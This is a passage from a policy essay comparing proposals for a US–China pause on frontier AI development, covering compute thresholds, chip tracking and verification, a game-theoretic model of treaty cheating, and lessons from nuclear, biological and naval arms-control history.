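To reach a workable deal, negotiators would need to agree on what both countries must stop, how they would check each other and what they would do about a breach. Two groups have written detailed proposals, one a draft treaty and the other a year-by-year scenario. They disagree about when to stop and whether AI research should stay open.

### A draft treaty and a scenario

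*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty article by article. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would run an executive council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections, and other countries would join over time.

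The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It bans new runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and the relevant limit need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The ban on new runs starts below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

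A second set of rules covers chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to stay undeclared could break the ban only very slowly. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could cap how many chips factories make each year.

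Finally, the draft bans research that would make frontier AI more capable or undermine the inspections. Without this ban, developers could get better models from the same number of operations.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, is a recommendation in the form of a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Lawfare that it simply assumes the American government does what the group recommends. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the steps:

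1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips.
2. They declare and track down the chips that already exist.
3. They move nearly all chips into licensed data centres that the other side can audit, and allow training only there.
4. Companies keep developing AI under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount.
5. In 2035, they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make more capable AI safe.
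6. They resume development in 2040.

Each country would also see all of the other's AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the main way the two governments would decide what to regulate.

The MIRI draft therefore stops development at once and for as long as necessary, while Plan A permits years of further progress before a pause that lasts five years in the scenario. Alexander argues against going more slowly because the deal might collapse, a secret project might eventually succeed, and better chips and algorithms might let people train dangerous models on hardware that nobody can track. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement might fail for such reasons, but they think five years might not be enough to make superintelligence safe. They also doubt that AI systems could safely do most of the safety research, because systems capable of it might themselves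 be unsafe.

### What inspectors could check

Either proposal would fail if one country could quietly keep developing AI. How easily the other could detect this depends on what it has to look for:

| | Methods that exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Inspectors in a small number of factories, sales records | Full knowledge of newer supply chains, especially China's |
| Large data centres | Power use, visible buildings, customer records | A reliable way to find small clusters |
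| Training runs | Inspectors on site, cameras, switching chips off | Secure devices that show what running chips are doing |
| Algorithmic research | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | A reliable way to detect work that needs few chips |
| Secret state projects | Spying, surprise inspections | Proof that no such project exists |

Chip production is the easiest to monitor because so few companies can do it. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) says TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's status would complicate a treaty with China, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the treaty behind them.

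Existing chips are harder to find in smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Because most chips are in large data centres, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of them, though no pair of rival governments has ever attempted such a count.

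After inspectors find a data centre, they still need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. The operator could log everything the chips do, and inspectors could then rerun a random sample of that work and check that the results match. Suppose the log divides the work into equal pieces, a secret training run takes up 500 of them, and inspectors rerun 1% of all pieces. The chance that they pick at least one of the 500 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. But this works only if the log covers every chip and inspectors can tell a false entry from a harmless difference between two runs.

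Engineers are still building the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system for rerunning work, which uses a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The company is also working on network taps and power analysis. Alexander expects the technology that Plan A needs to take one or two years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for security features inside chips that could resist a skilled government, though weaker versions might take only months. The cost looks manageable. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than 10 billion dollars and that verification would then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

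A pause could begin before this equipment is ready, because inspectors can already confirm that chips have no power. The MIRI draft requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. People would then lose access to the existing models those chips run, so better equipment would mainly help by keeping more of those models available during a pause. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects research to reduce the costs and security concerns of verification. He is more pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, but a limit on large training runs would not need such rules.

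### Ideas and hidden chips

Algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than training. Scher and colleagues use an estimate, close to the one Carlsmith cites, that better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A single discovery can also produce roughly two years' progress at once. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

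Scher and colleagues would ban the relevant research and have inspectors interview the people able to do it, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Plan A relies on openness instead. If each side sees the other's research, neither can build up a private lead in methods without hiding its researchers as well as its chips. But a secret project or a third country could use every published improvement. A ban would protect better against hidden chips, because a secret project would have to make its own discoveries. But it would be harder to check than openness, because inspectors would have to establish that thousands of people are not doing research that needs only a few chips or none.

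The same choice affects how much those hidden chips matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country with 1.5% of its chips in a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But if better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, in under four years that 1.5% could do as much as the country's whole stock could at the start. The estimate presumably depends on the deal also slowing algorithmic research. A government could also hide more chips than the other side expects, since the 98.5% is only an estimate of what inspectors would find.

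### When is a pause worth breaking?

Even good inspections have to be worth their cost to both governments. Gan, whose estimates of how fast a follower catches up appear above, models this as a game. Two countries agree to pause and pay for monitoring, and each then decides whether to develop AI in secret. In his main example, a country's payoffs before paying for monitoring are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
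|---|---|---|
| You pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| You advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan builds these numbers from assumptions about what governments value. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over the future is worth another 4 in total, which the two countries split equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance, and developing AI costs more than pausing. If both pause, for example, each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, where 0.2 is the cost of pausing. Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

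Monitoring changes the game because a country that catches its rival in time can restart its own programme, which leaves both with 1.0. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a continuing breach, and w the response window in months. The chance of catching a breach in time is 1 − e^(−m×w), so a secret programme does not pay if

m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

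In this example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a breach. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by pausing together rather than racing. That limits m to about 0.056, so the pause can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

The window shrinks during the pause. Compute doubles every six months in the model even if nobody trains anything, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. A faster catch-up requires more monitoring, until one month the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth:

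| Assumptions | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | It cannot start |

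Safety research helps because it makes pausing together safer and therefore more valuable. Gan applies the 32% reduction in risk from his simulation to the assumed 10% risk, which lowers it to 6.8%. The model stops applying at 31.8 months, because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a cheater could catch up.

These dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring. He counts falling behind during the pause as a decisive loss, although in his simulation the leader can restart later and still finish first. The more reliable result is that danger can grow even when the gap in capability stays the same. This suggests a remedy already in the MIRI draft, a cap on chip production. A cap would make the window shrink more slowly, and in Gan's model the window would stop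 shrinking if compute stopped growing. Plan A, by contrast, lets compute grow quickly and pauses for five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or much larger gains from cooperation.

A 32% chance of detection would also be hard to defend to a legislature. It deters a rival that calculates exactly as the model assumes, but a rival that cheats anyway would escape detection 68% of the time. Reducing the chance of escaping detection to at most 10% from the start would cost each country about 5.2 in Gan's units for monitoring, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

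The threat to restart may not be believable either. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from his simulation (80% for a race and 2.3% for a joint pause of 36 months), the leader would rather stay paused than race, even after catching its rival cheating, so no amount of monitoring deters a breach. After about six months of safety research, restarting becomes safe enough for the threat to work, and the pause can hold from then until month 10.4. If racing at full speed carries a 25% risk for a single country, the threat works from the start, but a pause is worth so little that it can hold only for the first few days. A government that fears AI enough to want a pause may therefore be too afraid to punish a breach by racing, and would need another punishment, such as trade sanctions.

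Gan's model leaves out several things that could make an agreement harder to keep. It assumes that monitoring costs money but doesn't expose military secrets, though Coe and Vaynman consider that exposure the central problem. It also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that there are no third countries. Another omission could make the model too pessimistic. The two governments can't renew or renegotiate the deal, and the prospect of future cooperation could give them more reason to keep it. Even where Gan's conditions hold, both countries racing remains a stable outcome, so the conditions show when a pause is possible, not that governments would choose one.

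### Ending the pause, and people outside it

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has asked what would end a pause, what would happen in third countries, and what would stop researchers from moving.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems act as people intend) have years of proven success, experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and the world has strong controls on misuse. Governments could disagree, for example, about how many years are enough and which experts count. Because the council needs consensus, either government could keep the restrictions in place, and a country that thought it was ready would have to persuade its rival or withdraw. Plan A gives a date, but Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not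 solved the problem by then. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains only half a deal, because it explains in detail how the two governments would see each other's compute but not how they would make decisions.

I think this objection is more serious than the technical ones. Engineers can improve a network tap, but two governments that disagree about whether AI is safe enough have no judge to turn to. When to end the pause is also part of the terms, so they would have the same reasons to hold out over it as over the size of each country's share. They could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on the tests, who runs them, and what happens if the results are unclear.

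The two proposals also disagree about third countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would reach the frontier within about two years. Their draft would deny chips to countries that stay out, and permit sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a project. Alexander thinks no other country could do much with AI, and describes the benefits that Plan A offers them (data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth) as a nice gesture rather than a necessity. His view is plausible while chips remain scarce and a few countries control their production, but it becomes less plausible each year as training gets cheaper. Scher and colleagues also count 50 to 100 existing models above their limit for new training, many of which anyone can download.

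Controlling chips also partly answers Ball's question about researchers. A researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement would find few chips there to train a large model, but could still look for better algorithms. Moving therefore weakens a ban on research more than a ban on training.

Other critics think the right time to stop is now or never. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that waiting makes restraint harder. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that governments may build secret data centres once they see how much AI matters to their power, and that chips will spread to more places. They add that if a company trains a model that can automate AI research, inspectors will also have to control how people run it, since running it could produce the better algorithms that the agreement is meant to prevent. Plan A deliberately accepts this last problem, because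 it pauses only after such systems exist.

But waiting has some advantages for a treaty. Verification equipment should improve, and serious accidents could persuade governments that have so far refused. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist today and propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance. These arguments support starting now on the parts that take longest, such as registering chips and testing inspection equipment, even if the pause itself should come later.

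### What a national pause would also need

Many of these requirements have little to do with rivalry between states. A government that paused AI development only at home would still have to define a training run, lower its thresholds as algorithms improved, distinguish training from other uses of chips, and decide when to stop. It would also have to restrict algorithmic research, or companies would still make progress without large training runs. Under either kind of pause, the US government would probably have to compensate owners for any chips it seized, because the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for property it takes for public use.

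Civil liberties would also be an issue in both cases. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls the fear of mass surveillance one of the most common objections to Plan A. Tracking chips would affect few private individuals if the threshold stayed near 16 H100s. Interviewing researchers about their ideas would be more intrusive, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse parts of their system.

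A national pause needs less in some respects than a pause between rival states. A government that pauses alone does not have to admit a rival's inspectors to its military data centres, prove that it has no secret project of its own, or get another government's consent to resume. It can require every company to report its chips, and police can search for those that companies hide. The MIRI draft relies on the same powers, with foreign inspectors watching, so an international pause requires most of what a national one does.

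People and companies could more easily avoid a pause in one country than a joint pause by moving abroad. If only the United States paused, a researcher who wanted to keep training larger models could move to a company in China. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the researcher would have to find a third country with enough chips.

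## What does the history of arms control show?

No two rival states have paused AI development together, so people who disagree about whether they could often argue from the history of arms control. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites the American–Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate, and the failure of an American plan for atomic energy in 1946 as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty. There are more examples of both kinds, but we can learn little from counting them until we know why governments attempted those agreements and not others.

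### Why counting treaties misleads

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use a story about school orchestras to show why a good compliance record can mislead. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states tend to choose treaties that are easy to comply with.

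A treaty's "depth" is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. A punishment lasting two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even a permanent punishment can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

A made-up example shows how much this can distort a count of successes. Suppose states could attempt 100 agreements, of which 20 are easy and succeed 90% of the time, while 80 are demanding and succeed 10% of the time. If they attempt all the easy ones and only 10 of the demanding ones, 19 of the 30 attempts succeed, or 63%, even though a demanding agreement still has only a 10% chance of success.

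National laws are selected in a similar way, since legislative leaders seldom schedule votes they expect to lose. A fairer test would compare domestic and international outcomes for a single technology, taking into account how much each rule demanded. Atomic energy in 1946 is the closest case to such a test.

### Atomic energy at home and abroad

When the Second World War ended, the US Army owned the factories that had made the first atomic bombs, and no law settled who should run them in peacetime. In October 1945, supporters of the military introduced the May–Johnson bill, which would have given the armed forces a large role. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that about thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby and give interviews. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced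 a rival bill that would put civilians in charge.

News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 strengthened the military's supporters. McMahon's side kept civilian control but accepted strict secrecy and a committee to represent the armed forces. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, ten months after the first bill. The act set up a commission of five civilians, which took over the factories the following January. The government became the only lawful owner of the uranium and plutonium that could fuel a bomb, and private companies could work with them only under its supervision.

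Meanwhile, the United Nations had created its own atomic energy commission. In March 1946, a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed a plan for the commission, largely drafted by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread these plants among countries so that no state would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages. Countries could run civilian power stations on fuel treated to make it useless in weapons, but this treatment never became a reliable safeguard.

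Truman's representative at the commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, made the plan tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators that no country could veto in the Security Council, and he left uranium mining to private industry. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the survey as a hidden American veto, because the United States would learn Soviet secrets early and could still pull out before giving up much.

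Baruch presented the plan in June and told the delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Every country would first destroy its atomic weapons, within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. Each government was asking the other to give up its main advantage first, which was the bomb for the Americans and secrecy for the Soviets. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed it.

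Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were getting worse, and both continued their bomb programmes during the talks. By mid-1946, the American administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Soviet officials also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme.

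The Americans also overestimated how long their lead would last, and a country that expects to stay ahead for decades has little reason to trade its lead away. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the Soviets to take much longer, and the public trusted him because he had access to the most secrets. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

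American public opinion did not help either. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway. Baruch then insisted so strongly on abolishing the Security Council veto that he left himself little room to compromise. Yet the veto hardly mattered, because other countries could still respond to a treaty violation outside the Council.

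These two cases are weaker evidence than they first appear that coordination is easier at home. Congress passed a law in ten months while the two superpowers failed to agree, but the law did not require the United States to stop anything. The commission existed partly to make bombs, and the American stockpile grew from about seven at the end of 1946 to more than 100 in 1949. The Baruch Plan would eventually have ended that stockpile. A fair domestic equivalent would have been a law against making atomic bombs in America, and nothing suggests that Congress would have passed one.

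The law was also easy to pass for reasons that had little to do with governments' power over companies. The government already owned the factories, so no industry stood to lose a business it had built. Supporters of the rival bills all wanted a law but disagreed over who should run atomic energy. The Act made international cooperation harder in one respect, by cutting off most sharing of atomic information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

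Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They recommend learning from how officials reasoned rather than from the outcome. The argument about who goes first carries over best, since it will arise again in any deal where one side reveals its facilities and the other gives up its lead.

### Limits that rivals did accept

Governments later agreed on parts of what the Baruch Plan would have covered. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, and *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that limits on nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons followed. Los Alamos National Laboratory sees the plan's legacy in today's nuclear safeguards. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible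 than a world monopoly on a dangerous technology.

The main agreements differ widely in what they demanded and how governments could check them:

| Agreement | Main limit | How parties checked | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Naval attachés, published plans; no inspections | 1923–1936 |
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Air samples and sensors outside the country | Since 1963 |
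| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Only five countries may have nuclear weapons | IAEA inspections in the other countries | Since 1970 |
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | 1972–1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Two missile defence sites each, later one | Satellites | 1972–2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site | 1988–2019 |
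| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads each on long-range forces | Inspectors and exchanges of data | 1994–2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year | 2011–2026 |

The Washington Naval Treaty is probably the best evidence that rivals can accept painful limits. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleship tonnage in fixed proportions, with Japan allowed 60% of the American or British total. They scrapped existing ships and cancelled others under construction. But the treaty changed their plans less than the scrapping suggests, because Congress was already reluctant to pay for a naval race.

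It was also violated more than any other agreement in the table, according to Downs and colleagues. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were nearly 36,000 tons each, above the 33,000-ton limit for converted battle cruisers. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than Japan had announced. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from responding to those they knew about or suspected. An AI agreement that relies on each side threatening to resume development could have the same problem, because detecting a breach does little good if leaders cannot get support at home for a response.

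Still, the treaty ended because Japan would no longer accept a smaller navy than its rivals, not because ships were overweight. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Fearon's point that states struggle over the terms of a deal as well as over cheating therefore also applies after a deal is signed. A country that accepts unfavorable terms when it is weak may reject them once it has grown stronger.

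### A pause on nuclear tests

Nuclear testing offers a closer parallel to a reciprocal pause. From November 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and carried out dozens of tests within about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States, which had made fewer preparations, resumed underground testing within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

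This pause lasted almost three years, longer than many critics of an AI pause would expect. Its end shows that one side can secretly prepare to resume while the other becomes less ready, and that a country outside the pause can give the parties a reason to leave. Both are dangers for an AI pause too. But the three governments resumed negotiations and reached a treaty less than two years later, so the collapse of a pause need not rule out a later agreement.

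The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered only the tests that outsiders could detect reliably. Underground tests were harder to tell apart from earthquakes, so the American government asked for seven inspections of suspicious sites a year. The Soviets offered at most three, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more than half of all its tests after signing. If negotiators took the same approach with AI, they would limit large data centres and leave out algorithmic research, and much of the progress might then come from that research.

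### Keeping others out, and limiting missiles

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union, which both had nuclear weapons, cooperated to stop other countries from getting them. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Four of them, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, are not among the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member.

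The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves only part of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because many members never wanted a bomb and others relied on American protection. It also asked little of the superpowers in the short term. The United States and China may likewise find it easier to agree that no third country should build superintelligence than to stop building it themselves.

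The missile agreements at first required only slightly more of the superpowers. When they signed SALT I, the United States was not building new launchers for land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. The agreement did not stop either side from putting more warheads on each missile. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have required some cuts in launchers, but Downs and colleagues report that it let total warheads grow by 50% to 70%. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set stricter limits, on missile defences, and lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew to build a larger defence system.

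Later agreements went further. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and Soviet and American inspectors watched the other side destroy them. START I cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues accept that the cuts were large but doubt they count as deep cooperation, because the Soviet political system that the treaties restrained was disappearing. If a rivalry has to fade before states will make deep cuts, these treaties are weak evidence of what the United States and China could agree on now.

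They also ended when relations worsened again. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Its limits had lasted fifteen years, which is very long by the standards of AI development. A pause of that length could give researchers a great deal of time for safety work.

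### Biological weapons

A president can sometimes give up a weapon without a treaty or a new law. In November 1969, Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. He could do this alone because the armed forces ran the programme and answered to him. His officials doubted that the weapons were worth much because they were slow and unpredictable, poorer countries might copy them, and the United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

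Nixon therefore did exercise unilateral restraint, but it demanded little of him. The American government gave up a weapon it thought it could do without, while Trump's administration regards AI as central to national power. Nixon also commanded the people he told to stop, and did not have to restrain private companies with investors and customers.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed, then greatly expanded its secret programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but the Russian government admitted it only in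 1992, after defectors had described the programme.

In this case, the national decision held better than the treaty, at least in the United States, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building the largest biological weapons programme in history. The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied, because American officials could not prove that they had stopped, and some Soviet officials believed that the Americans were hiding a programme too. A country that paused AI unilaterally without opening its data centres would have the same difficulty convincing its rival.

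*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, which can make an AI agreement harder to verify than a missile agreement. Biological weapons pose a similar problem. Laboratories that make them can look much like laboratories that make vaccines, and both can be small, whereas nuclear tests and missile silos are much easier to see. In this respect, a limit on large clusters of chips would resemble a limit on missiles, while a ban on a line of research would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention.

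### When the Senate was the obstacle

The US Constitution makes treaties harder to approve than ordinary laws by requiring the consent of two-thirds of the senators who vote. Several times, American diplomats reached agreements with rivals that the Senate did not approve.

The longest delay was over the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. American diplomats had promoted the ban, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry campaigned against it, and in 1926 the Senate sent it back to committee without a vote. The Soviet Union joined in 1928 and Britain in 1930. President Nixon resubmitted the protocol in 1970, but senators and the administration disagreed about whether it covered the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. The Senate approved it in December 1974, and the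 United States ratified it in 1975, 50 years after signing it.

Olson's theory fits the 1926 campaign well, since a few organised groups with much to lose defeated a measure that offered everyone else a small and uncertain benefit. However, the long delay in ratifying the protocol mattered less than one might expect, because it did not ban making or storing the weapons, and many countries reserved the right to use them in retaliation. The United States did not use lethal gas in the Second World War, even though it had not ratified the protocol.

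The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would have banned the underground tests that the 1963 treaty still allowed. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign it, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small explosions, and feared that American weapons would become unreliable without tests. The treaty failed to win even a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule did not cause its defeat, though the rule may have affected how hard either side worked for the remaining votes.

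Congress had already restricted nuclear testing by ordinary law. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had stopped testing, it imposed a nine-month moratorium and ordered American tests to end by late 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 lifted the legal ban, but Clinton and his successors continued the moratorium for decades. The domestic pause was therefore easier to adopt than the treaty and lasted well beyond the treaty's defeat.

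Many senators who could accept a moratorium rejected a treaty, plausibly because a president or Congress could end the moratorium whenever the arsenal needed a test, while leaving a treaty could harm diplomatic relations. This suggests that a domestic rule can be easier to adopt because it is easier to reverse. A similar trade-off could arise with AI, where a temporary American pause might win votes that a long treaty would lose but give China less assurance that the pause would continue.

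After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to postpone its vote on the SALT II treaty, and the vote never took place. Both governments still kept to most of the treaty's limits for several years. The Senate had the formal power to block the treaty, but the immediate reason for the delay was the Soviet invasion, so it makes little sense to call the failure to ratify purely domestic.

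Selection affects the Senate's record too. The Senate approved the 1963 test ban by 80 votes to 19, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. These margins make approval look easier than it is, because presidents have good reason to drop a treaty, or soften it during negotiations, when they expect to lose. The more recent vote on New START was closer, at 71 to 26, six votes more than it needed. A treaty that stopped American companies from training better models would demand more than New START did, and it would face an industry that spends heavily on lobbying.

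### How far the comparison reaches

The start of the nuclear age resembles the present in several ways. Experts warned of a catastrophe that nobody had yet seen in full, officials disagreed about how long the American lead would last, and secrecy made it hard for outsiders to challenge them. The American and Soviet governments could both see that the technology would bring military power. Rendall and colleagues expect plans for an international AI monopoly to run into some of the obstacles that blocked control of atomic energy.

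But in 1946 governments funded and controlled almost all nuclear work, while private companies lead AI development. The Atomic Energy Act is therefore weaker evidence that domestic regulation is easy, since a comparable AI law would have to take decisions away from those companies. Treaties on AI are also harder to carry out, because a government that signs one has to control companies as well as its own laboratories.

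AI also has far more civilian value than most of the weapons in the table. Battleships and missiles had no customers outside the armed forces. Zaidi and Dafoe note that even nuclear power had uncertain economic value in the 1940s, whereas AI is already a major commercial technology used worldwide. A government and its voters would therefore give up more by pausing AI than by limiting most of those weapons.

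Falling behind may also be more dangerous in AI than in nuclear weapons. Once a country can destroy its attacker after suffering a nuclear strike, extra warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a limit without matching its rival exactly. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power. If they are right, restraint between rivals would be harder to achieve for AI than it was in the missile agreements.

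Some differences favour an AI agreement. The powers that negotiated over nuclear weapons in 1946 had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers have more in common and know more about each other. A country that won the AI race could also lose control of its own AI systems, a danger that the atomic bomb did not pose to its owner.

The speed of AI development may be the biggest problem for a treaty. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and during its five-year freeze on missile launchers both sides kept adding warheads to the missiles it allowed. An AI treaty that fixed a limit on training compute for five years would weaken in a similar way, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within the limit. A national regulator could lower its limit every year under a single law, but rival governments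 would have to agree on each reduction or on a schedule in advance.

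## What does the history of regulating industry and science show?

Private companies that face a limit on AI can lobby against it, lose customers to foreign competitors, or move their work abroad. Governments have met these problems before with chemical makers, energy companies, banks and biologists. In some of those cases a government adopted a strict national rule first, but in others it would not act until competing countries agreed to do the same.

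### Ozone

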